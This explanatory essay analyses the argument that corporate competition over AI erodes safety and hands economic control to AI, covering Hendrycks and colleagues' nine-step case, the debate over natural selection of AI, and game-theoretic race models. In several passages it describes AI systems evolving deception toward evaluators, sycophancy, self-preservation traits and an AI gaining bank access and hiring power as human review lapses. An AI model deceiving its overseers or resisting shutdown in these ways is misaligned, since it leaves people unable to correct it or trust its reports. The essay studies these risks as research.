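# The corporate AI race: how competition may erode safety and transfer economic control to AI

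## The 2023 argument about companies racing to deploy AI

The corporate AI race is the competition among companies to build AI, sell it, and use it in place of people. The corporate race argument holds that this competition is itself dangerous because it leads companies to neglect safety and to hand economic decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take back control of them. The safety concern applies mostly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, while the concern about handing over decisions applies to every firm that buys AI.

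In June 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside set out the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They wrote for a wide audience and warn in a footnote to the abstract that they use imagery, stories and a simplified style. They sort catastrophic risks from AI into four categories. "Malicious use" is deliberate harm, such as making a pathogen with an AI's help. "AI race" covers competition that pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or to cede control to them. "Organizational risks" are accidents in the organizations that develop and run AI. "Rogue AIs" are systems that people fail to control because the systems are more intelligent.

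"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" places the corporate race in its second category of risk, alongside the military race between states. It describes the cause of this category as environmental or structural, meaning that the harm comes from the incentives competitors face and does not require anyone to be malicious or careless by nature. The argument would hold even if every AI executive were sincere about safety, which makes it harder to answer than a complaint about greed.

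### The argument in nine steps

Hendrycks and colleagues write in continuous prose and treat safety and automation in separate subsections. Numbered, their reasoning about safety runs as follows:

1. **Rivalry rewards speed.** A company gains an advantage by offering the first product to a market rather than the safest one.
2. **Careful firms fall behind.** Rigorous safety procedures take time, so a developer that slows down gives an advantage to less scrupulous ones.
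3. **Firms release unsafe systems.** Even companies that would like to take more care go along in order to survive. They put more effort into capability than into safety, and they deploy powerful AI before anyone understands how to make it safe.

The reasoning about automation starts from a different place:

4. **AI undercuts human labour.** AI systems come to do more and more tasks faster, better and more cheaply than employees. They work around the clock, and a company can run many copies at once.
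5. **Firms that refuse AI lose.** A company that keeps its human staff is like a clothing maker that keeps its hand looms.
6. **Business speeds up.** Problems become so complex and fast-moving that only AI can keep pace with them.
7. **People delegate more decisions.** Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make, with or without later review. It spreads to nearly all intellectual work and eventually to physical work.
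8. **Skills fade.** People have little reason to acquire knowledge that they will never use. The authors call the result enfeeblement: a loss of skill and understanding so deep that people cannot resume control.
9. **People cannot recover control.** They depend on AI systems for basic needs and no longer know how to run things without them.

The two strands are independent. Steps 1 to 3 could lead to disaster in an economy where AI replaced no one. Even if every product worked as advertised, steps 4 to 9 could all still happen, and they would happen more easily, since people delegate most readily to systems that perform well. Later writers on gradual disempowerment developed this second possibility at length.

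The two strands also rest on different kinds of support. The safety strand cites Microsoft's hurried launch of its Bing chatbot in 2023 and three industrial disasters: the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and Bhopal. The automation strand relies on the looms, economist Wassily Leontief's 1952 prediction that machines would replace more and more workers, and a comparison with the film *WALL-E*. It also includes a hypothetical in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person, might make decades of progress in a few months. None of this is data on firms that have automated, and little such data existed in 2023. Most steps of the argument are accordingly hedged with "may" or "could".

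In steps 4 and 5, firms adopt AI because their rivals do, but by step 7 people hand over functions "out of convenience". This change of motive deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. A firm that automates only to keep up with a rival would stop if the rival stopped, but people who delegate because it is easier would carry on. An agreement that ended the race could therefore stop the adoption in steps 4 and 5 without stopping the handover of functions from step 7 onward.

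### The economic ideas behind it

Suppose two pizza shops on the same street deliver by motorbike. Both promise delivery in forty minutes, and each earns 100 a night. If one shop promises twenty minutes instead, its riders speed and it takes customers from its neighbour, so it earns 130 while the neighbour earns 60. The neighbour then makes the same promise. The customers split evenly again, and each shop earns 90 after paying for damaged motorbikes.

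An *externality* is a harm or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. For example, the figures above do not include the injury to a pedestrian knocked down by a rider. A *collective action problem* is a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. Each shop does better by promising twenty minutes whatever the other does (130 instead of 100, or 90 instead of 60), but when both promise it, they get 90 instead of the 100 they could have had. A *race to the bottom* is competition that leads firms to take less care than they would choose if they could decide together. This would happen if the shops went on to promise fifteen minutes and then ten. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, explains AI races using the structure of the shops' collective action problem, which game theorists call the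 prisoner's dilemma.

These ideas overlap, but an externality can exist without a race, which matters for AI. A pizza shop with no rival would still let its riders go somewhat too fast, because pedestrians bear part of the harm. Merging the two shops would end the race but leave the externality. Similarly, a frontier developer can lose no more than everything it owns, while a catastrophe could do far more damage than that to the rest of the world, so the developer has reason to take too little care even without competitors.

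### The story "Autonomous Economy"

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their account of competition with a one-page story. It contains no dates, no named companies and no figures.

In the argument's scenario, people first let AI systems draft their emails, find that the systems do it faster and better than any person could, and give them more jobs with less supervision (step 4, AI undercuts human labour). Companies then automate whole processes and departments, and their competitors feel compelled to do the same (step 5, firms that refuse AI lose). AI systems come to make many decisions and increasingly deal with one another. Because they evaluate information much faster than people do, activity speeds up in most areas (step 6, business speeds up). Developments become too fast for anyone to follow, so it makes sense to hand over still more control (step 7, people delegate more decisions).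 Acceleration and delegation reinforce each other until the economy runs without human direction.

At that point people see little reason to learn anything, and they lose the ability to look after and govern themselves. AI companions, which demand no compromise, also weaken their social skills (step 8, skills fade). People's dependence on AI has become too deep to undo. Some people have also become convinced that AI systems deserve rights, which rules out switching some of them off (step 9, people cannot recover control).

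One part of the story doesn't correspond to any of the nine steps. While companies are automating, people make more copies of the best-performing models and unwittingly spread traits such as deception and self-preservation wherever those traits help a model succeed. Charming systems that form personal relationships multiply and become hard to remove. In the last lines, these traits cause the catastrophe, as AI systems pursue their goals without regard for human wellbeing. Without this part, the story would end with people helpless but looked after, which the authors also consider a serious loss because humanity would no longer be in effective control.

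The story leaves out the safety part of the argument, since no company in it ships a defective product to beat a rival to market. Nobody pushes back against automation either. There is no regulator, no customer who insists on dealing with a person, and no firm that automates a department, regrets it and hires people again. A one-page illustration can hardly include everything, but the real economy could differ from it in these ways.

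Hendrycks (2023) had presented an earlier version of the argument three months before, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which describes more precisely how supervision ends. At first, human overseers check an AI's output carefully. After months or years without needing to correct it, the company drops the checks for efficiency. Suppose an AI has produced targeted advertisements for a year from detailed descriptions. The company finds it simpler to ask for a whole new campaign based on past successes. To carry out such open-ended goals, the AI may receive access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. In this version, an outsider could test step 7 by measuring whether firms cut back review after a long run without errors.

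### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe this competition in evolutionary terms. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI systems meet these conditions because many developers build many different systems, developers base new models on successful ones and rivals imitate them, and some systems spread more widely than others. Selection favours whatever helps a system to spread, and in nature that is often selfishness. They call an AI selfish if its behaviour expands its influence at the expense of people, whether or not it intends this. An AI that takes over a task and leaves many people jobless would count. In one of their examples, a system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can outcompete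 one with the rule "never break the law" because it has more options. In their account, companies have very little choice, because a firm that gives up some competitiveness to select unselfish systems loses ground to a firm that does not.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object that this reasoning conflates two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions are loose enough that dog breeding meets them, but the expectation of selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. AI models resemble the dogs, they argue, because developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw. Domesticated animals can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs show, but the outcome depends on what the breeders want. A competitive market need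 not change this. Airlines compete hard, and flying has grown safer because passengers and regulators insist on it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than selfish.

The objection is weaker for traits that breeders cannot see, because they cannot select against them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, so that directed choice among possible designs replaces random mutation. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's reproductive success on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Boudry and Friederich had argued that a system that hides its motives from its breeders must already have selfish motives to hide. Harris's result does not require such motives, only that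 deception adds to reproductive success. Sycophancy fits the same pattern, and Hendrycks had listed merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI to spread. Replacing human judgement with purely objective tests could reduce the risk, though much of what companies want from AI is hard to test that way.

Both sides argued largely without experiments until Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues ran one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Populations of twenty AI agents did arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. New agents with reworded copies of successful agents' instructions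 replaced those that went bankrupt. Nobody told the agents about the prices or the bankruptcies.

Agents in both markets started with 1,000 units and at first lost an average of about 210 a round. Averaged over ten runs of each market, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% where agents paid for errors and fell from 37% to 10% where they paid for text. In a comparison group, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change varied too much between runs to be statistically significant. Some of the improvement in the market that charged for errors may therefore come from the rewording itself. Accuracy in the market that charged for text fell despite this upward drift, so selection is the natural explanation for the decline.

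This result partly supports each side. The populations became what the payment rule rewarded, as the comparison with breeding would predict. But the token market's payment rule neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, and accuracy still collapsed because short answers tend to be wrong in this task. A firm that picks its AI systems on cost could similarly lose a property it never thought to measure, without anyone deciding to give it up. The experiment supports no broader conclusion. The researchers chose a task in which they knew that length and accuracy go together, they included no customer who minded wrong answers, and nothing resembling selfishness evolved.

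*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer to showing selfishness. Its agents competed for bids across 50 scenarios and revised their own strategies as they went. They drifted toward deception even where honest strategies remained viable, and they won bids without becoming more capable. But because each agent changed its own strategy in pursuit of a payoff, this was learning under competition rather than selection among variants.

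The dispute depends on a distinction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make in *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger, but they disagree with him about whether competition between companies leads to such systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that it will, because companies will put AI systems in charge of developing other AI systems. This expectation remains the weakest-supported part of the evolutionary account, but the nine steps do not depend on it, because firms can neglect safety and people can lose their skills whether or not AI evolves in any interesting sense.

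### The ranking of races above other causes

Hendrycks and colleagues end their discussion of the corporate race by judging that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be a failure to coordinate to halt the AI races, both military and corporate. By an existential catastrophe they mean one from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction, a permanent dystopia, or enfeeblement through very rapid automation. This judgement explains why the remedies they propose for races rely more on regulation and international agreement than on engineering.

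They attach no probability to it and offer no calculation. They say their method is to ask what could go wrong, and they acknowledge that some of their scenarios are incompatible with one another. This is a sensible way to list dangers, but it can't rank them. The links they draw between the categories support the ranking better. A company in a hurry might spend too little on information security, so that someone steals a model and misuses it, or might give its researchers too little time to learn how to control the next one. If every death in such cases is attributed to racing, races will rank near the top of almost any list. The ranking then depends less on the odds of any one disaster than on how many disasters a race makes more likely.

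### Too little care, too much delegation, no way back

The argument contains three claims that are easy to confuse: that firms take too little care, that they delegate too much to AI, and that the result cannot be reversed. Any one of them can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

Every product carries some risk, so the claim about care needs a standard of comparison. That standard could be the care firms would take if they could decide together, or the care they would take if they had to pay for all the harm they cause. A list of accidents does not establish either standard. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Challenger explosion, Chernobyl and an anthrax leak at a Soviet military laboratory as disasters that happened with little competitive pressure. Better evidence would be a case in which a company shortened its tests or dropped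 a safeguard because a rival was about to release a product, or a comparison of similar firms under strong and weak competition.

The number of firms using AI is weak evidence of whether they delegate too much. A company that lets software route its delivery vans has delegated a decision and probably gained by it. Supporting the claim requires cases in which firms gave up review that was still catching errors worth catching, or handed over decisions they would have preferred to keep. It also requires evidence on step 5, where competition is supposed to push firms to delegate, showing whether firms that hold back actually lose customers and money to those that do not. If most of the firms that hold back survive, competition does not force firms to delegate.

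Irreversibility is the hardest of the three to establish, and the catastrophe depends on it, because a mistake that people can undo is harmful but not catastrophic. According to the 2023 paper, switching AI off might become impossible for several reasons. AI systems might run energy grids and hold know-how that no person has any longer. Users might resist, as they would resist the loss of Bitcoin, and some countries might grant AI systems rights. Most of these reasons would make a reversal difficult or unpopular rather than impossible, and societies do sometimes accept great hardship when they have to. Only the loss of know-how makes a reversal impossible for people who have agreed that they want one. Evidence could come from firms that try to run an automated department with people again, including how long the change takes, how much it costs, and whether anyone who knows the work is still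 there to teach it.

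## How competition can make firms release unsafe products early

Economists can examine the claim that corporate races erode safety by modeling what each company stands to gain from an early release and what it would then do. The formal study of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It came out ten years before Hendrycks and colleagues made their argument about corporate races.

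### A race with a single winner

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and no more than a disaster when e = 1.

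Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But lowering s also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n equally placed teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), and teams take full precautions if this value is 1 or more. No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call an equilibrium.

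Adding teams makes this race more dangerous. A team's gain from neglecting safety does not depend on the number of teams, but a team with many rivals will probably lose, and in this model a loser's carelessness does no harm. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful.

With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster. (At µ = 2, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping every precaution.)

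| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when cutting corners on safety is worth the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, but it makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. This is because a weak team that cuts corners is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

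The 2013 model's result about knowledge depends on the assumption that even the slightest lead guarantees victory. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager let luck affect the outcome too. The race is then often safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk rises as the losers' precautions matter more, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

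### A single firm deciding when to release

A race with one prize and no customers is a poor picture of companies selling chatbots. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model the release of a product over two periods. A firm can release in the first period, or test in the first and release in the second. A safe product earns a firm that has the market to itself a profit of 1 per period, and the other amounts are relative to that:

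- **λ** is the chance that the product is unsafe.
- **L** is the liability, meaning what the firm pays if an unsafe product does harm.
- **D** is the whole harm to society, of which L is the firm's part.
- **C** is the benefit that consumers get from a safe product in one period.
- **β** is the accuracy of the test, meaning the chance that it exposes an unsafe product. It never condemns a safe one.
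- **δ** is the weight of the second period relative to the first.
- **ρ** is the correlation between two firms' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both products are safe or both are unsafe).
- **k** is the share of the market that a firm keeps in the second period if it released first and a rival follows. It is more than half, and the excess is the first-mover advantage: the extra share or profit a firm keeps because it released first.

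An unsafe product does its harm in the period of its release, and the firm can then withdraw it without further damage.

A monopolist that releases at once expects (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL. If it tests first, it expects δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L], because it gives up a period of sales but pays only for the unsafe products that the test misses. Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that it prefers to wait when λ is greater than 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L). (If waiting would also lose money, it never releases at all.)

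With λ = 0.3, L = 2.5, δ = 1 and a perfect test, releasing at once is worth 0.65 and waiting is worth 0.70, so the monopolist waits. But if the test missed more than one in fifteen unsafe products, the monopolist would release immediately, because in this model releasing a product reveals for certain whether it is safe. Even a firm with no rivals can therefore have reason to test a product on the public.

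A safe product is worth 1 + C to society and an unsafe one does D of harm, so early release is worth (1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD to society and waiting is worth δ[(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λ(1 − β)D]. Dividing both by 1 + C gives the firm's two expressions, with D/(1 + C) in place of L. So if L = D/(1 + C), a monopolist makes the same choice society would. With C = 1 and D = 5, the right liability is 2.5. This is less than the whole harm because the firm collects only half of the benefit. A firm that had to pay all 5 would hold back some products that people would be better off having.

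The formula is hard to apply to catastrophes because the right liability grows with D and can exceed what the company is able to pay.

### Two firms with a reliable test

Now let two identical firms face these numbers, with ρ = 0.5 and k = 0.8. The chance that both products are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), or 0.595. The chance that only the first firm's product is safe is 0.105, and the same goes for the second firm's. Both are unsafe with probability 0.195. Firms that sell in the same period split the market, and with it the profits and the liability. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give one firm these payoffs:

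| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.4025 | 0.224 |
| **Firm releases early** | 0.531 | 0.3775 |

If both firms wait, each earns half the market when both products are safe (probability 0.595) and all of it when only its own is safe (probability 0.105), for an expected payoff of 0.595/2 + 0.105 = 0.4025. If only one firm releases early, it expects to lose 0.05 in the first period (0.7 in profit minus 0.75 in liability). In the second period it keeps 80% of the market if both products are safe and all of it if only its own is, which is worth 0.581, so its total is 0.531. The firm that waited gets the remaining 20% if both products are safe and the whole market if only its own is, which is worth 0.224. If both release early, neither has a head start, so each expects 0.4025 in the second period, the same as if both had waited. Each also bears half of the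 first-period loss, which leaves 0.3775.

In the model, a firm earns more by releasing early than by waiting: 0.531 rather than 0.4025 if its rival waits, and 0.3775 rather than 0.224 if its rival releases early. Both firms therefore release early, and each earns 0.025 less than if both had waited. Speed brings an advantage and the careful firm falls well behind, which supports the first two steps of the 2023 argument.

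The public fares worse than the firms. When both firms wait, the perfect test catches every unsafe product, so none reaches the public. The chance that both products are safe is 0.595, so when both firms release early, the chance that at least one unsafe product reaches the public is 1 − 0.595 = 40.5%. The resulting loss to society depends on D. If D is 5 and C is 1, society loses only 0.1 overall, because customers also get safe products a period sooner. If D is 50 and the liability stays at 2.5, society loses 13.6, but the firms still lose 0.025 each and have no more reason than before to wait.

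A small first-mover advantage is enough to start this race. If the first mover can expect to keep more than about 58% of the market, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Below 54%, both firms wait. Between these figures, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to, so both releasing early and both waiting are equilibria. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

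Firms are also more likely to race when their products are more similar. If one product being safe means the other is likely to be safe too, the firms will probably compete in the second period, which makes a head start valuable. This matters for AI because most developers build on similar methods.

Greater danger can end the race if the firms themselves are exposed to it. With λ at 0.4 instead of 0.3, and everything else the same, both firms wait. Higher liability can also end the race, but if courts set it at 2.5, the ideal level for a monopolist, both firms still race. Mutual waiting becomes an equilibrium once liability passes about 2.9, and it is the only equilibrium above about 3.5. Choi and colleagues suggest weakening first-mover advantages, for example through public support for open models, and limiting how alike AI systems become. They also think direct rules such as the EU's AI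 Act may be warranted, because governments may have few ways to do either.

### Weak tests and waiting for a rival

The same model also produces the opposite problem, in which firms wait too long to release. If tests are weak and the firms' risks are closely related, a firm's best available test is to let a rival release first and bear the risk.

Suppose that the risks are perfectly correlated, that the test catches 75% of unsafe products, and that λ = 0.4, L = 2.5, k = 0.6 and δ = 1. If only one firm releases early, it expects to lose 0.04, while the firm that waits expects to gain 0.24. Each firm expects to gain 0.10 if both release early and about 0.08 if both wait. Each does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait, even though both would earn more if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

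Entry is too low here only if judged by the firms' joint profit. If both firms wait, an unsafe product reaches the public with probability 17.5% (both products are unsafe and at least one passes its test), compared with 40% if they release early. Choi and colleagues show that when the harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society is best off if nobody releases early. The firms' reluctance to go first is therefore good for society when the risks are catastrophic.

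In their analysis, when liability equals a safe product's profit and the two periods count equally, a race to the bottom can occur at moderate levels of risk and insufficient entry can occur at higher levels. Neither occurs at the highest levels, where no firm releases early with or without competition. Competition therefore rewards speed only when a head start is worth more than what a firm could learn by watching a rival.

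### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms choose when to release a product but cannot make it safer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that can. These firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety slows the firm down but lowers the chance of "doom" if it does build AGI.

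Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put more weight on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, a firm can expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but the firms still race.

A simplified example shows why this behaviour is rational. Suppose that the winner gets a prize worth 100 if doom is avoided, that doom costs every firm 100 whether or not it raced, and that there is a 20% chance of doom whoever wins. A lone firm expects 80 − 20 = 60. Four equal firms each expect a quarter of 80, less 20, which is 0. Five expect −4 each. A firm that drops out of the five-way race expects −20, because the other four continue and it still faces the 20% chance of doom, with no chance at the prize. Each firm therefore does better by racing, though all five would prefer that nobody raced. In the full model, the risk of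 doom also rises with the number of firms.

Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account of the paper from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this a cancellation effect. A disaster that would hit a firm equally whatever it does doesn't affect its decision, and competition can then push firms into a "suicide region" where they deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss. The effect weakens if a firm can noticeably lower the total risk by leaving the market, which is more plausible if it is one of three frontier developers than one of thirty.

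In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more money or computing power raises the risk if there are more firms than the critical number, but can lower it if there are fewer, because a firm with resources to spare can put them into safety as well as capability. A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded market and do harm in a concentrated one. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda favours having fewer competitors and giving each more support. Few competition authorities would like that advice, and it depends on knowing whether the industry is above or below the critical number.

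Models differ on how the number of firms affects the danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached almost the opposite result to the one he published with co-authors a year later. In the 2025 model, players compete in an activity that threatens all of them if it crosses an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. Going from one firm to two raises the danger in both of Polborn's models, while the effect of a fifth or sixth firm depends on the model's assumptions.

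### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

Rivalry can make a developer go too fast, and so can the externality, the harm a catastrophe would do to others that the developer doesn't take into account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure the two effects separately. In its model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three, but each lab considers only its own loss.

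Gan models three labs advancing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule held all three to the pace that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Slowing down helps because safety research has more time to accumulate before the most dangerous stage. Only requiring each racing lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would still leave a 53.6% chance of catastrophe.

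Removing the contest but not the externality closes more than 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the gap depends on which of the two is removed first, and it averages 65% across both orders. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also infers the contest's share from an assumption that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. At that pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the externality can justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. But labs might also hurry because they underestimate the danger or trust themselves more than their rivals. Because the calculation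 would count those motives as rivalry too, it is only weak evidence that rivalry is the larger cause, though it better supports the claim that it could be.

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for every lab, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and find that a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Both find that rivals slow down, but they differ on how much. Gan also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, since none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research. Actual open releases come late and leave things out, so they will probably slow the labs less.

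### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The duopoly example is a prisoner's dilemma, like the pizza shops' choice of delivery times. People often use the same dilemma to explain why AI companies can't stop racing. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that whether the race has this structure depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe is.

Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, W the value of winning safely, and X the harm if it loses control. If neither side builds the AI, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qX, which is positive only if q is below W/(W + X). Below that cutoff, each side does better by building even if its rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure its rival will too, but still prefers to build if its rival builds, because an even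 chance of winning is better than losing the race to a rival's safe AI. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each will go after the stag if he trusts the other to join him.

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is a 10% chance of doom. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and xAI founder Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. On these numbers, the heads of frontier developers should be willing to stop if everyone else does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed.

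The cutoff depends on whose losses count. If winning would make a company that cares only about profit ten times as valuable, W is 9 and X, the loss of the company itself, is 1, so the cutoff is 90%. For an executive who counts the lives of everyone on Earth, the cutoff is far lower. A commenter on the essay adds that winning might mean a vastly longer life for the people who make the decision, which would raise W, and the essay's author concedes that company heads may well take this into account. So the same industry could be a prisoner's dilemma for its shareholders and a stag hunt for the people in charge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the dilemma differently, arguing that racing is not in a racer's own interest to begin with, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

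The economic models include both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. In the duopoly example, the firms face a stag hunt if the first mover's share is between 54% and 58%, and a prisoner's dilemma if it is larger. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep developing regardless of each other when the risk is low relative to the profits. When the risk is relatively high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops, so they need to coordinate.

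Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties, whereas in a stag hunt it can be enough for each side to be sure that the other will cooperate. That assurance may be hard to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that see each other's decisions immediately always stop eventually if the risk is high enough. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. Serious doubt about whether a rival would ever stop has the same effect. Faster news doesn't always help, because it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

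*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research catches up. When risk is low, racing is the only outcome. When risk is high, the firms pace themselves, and at intermediate risk either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts.

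In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge makes races more dangerous because each team chooses its precautions once, and learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to gamble. Knowledge makes races safer in the later models, where firms respond to each other over time and have a reason to hold back when they see a rival doing so. Companies that watch one another continuously are closer to the later models, at least for what they can see.

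### Lasting leads, recalls and safety that sells

Several results depend on the first mover keeping its advantage. Choi and colleagues give three reasons it might: users' data improves the product, a better AI helps to build the next one, and customers who have set up a system to suit their work are slow to leave. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping. RAND describes the same uncertainty about AGI. Rivals might invest and imitate until an early lead erodes, or AGI might differ enough from earlier technologies for the leader to stay ahead permanently. In the duopoly example, a share of 58% is enough to start a race, so the lead doesn't have to last forever. But a firm gains little from releasing early if its lead fades within months.

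The assumption that a firm can recall an unsafe product matters even more for the monopolist. If it couldn't recall the product, early release in the first example would be worth −0.10 instead of 0.65, and waiting would be far better. Irreversible harm should therefore make firms more careful, as long as they have to pay for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even of systems that threaten human survival. Since nobody would be left to sue after the worst disasters, that liability would have to make firms pay beforehand.

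Most of these models also treat safety only as a disadvantage in the race, though some safety work makes a product better. A reader raised this objection to *Racing to the Precipice* in the online discussion *AI arms race*, arguing that a system needs some safety to work at all in the real world. Emery and colleagues mention a model by Stafford and others in which safety and research progress complement each other.

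A small change to the 2013 model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fraction v of safety work improves the product enough to offset its effect on a team's score, so that precautions reduce the score by only (1 − v)s. The equilibrium level of safety then rises from µ/(en) to µ/[(1 − v)en]. For five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with µ = 2 and e = 1 as before, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20% when v is one half, and to zero when v is three fifths.

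Developers probably gain much more from some kinds of safety work than from others. Customers notice when a model ignores their instructions or deletes their files, so a developer that prevents these failures gains sales. But customers can't see whether a developer spent three months testing for a rare failure that none of them has met, and a rival that skipped those months would have a product that looks just as good. Competition puts the most pressure on precautions like this testing, because only the developer knows whether it took them.

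## What the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and Bhopal show

Formal models can show that competition might lead firms to neglect safety, but only historical and statistical evidence can show whether it does. Hendrycks and colleagues cite three disasters: the Ford Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind; the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months; and the leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Court records and official inquiries give a more mixed picture than the 2023 paper's short summaries. Rivalry was a clear cause of the 737 MAX's problems, one of several causes of the Pinto's, and at most a distant cause of the leak at Bhopal.

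### The Ford Pinto

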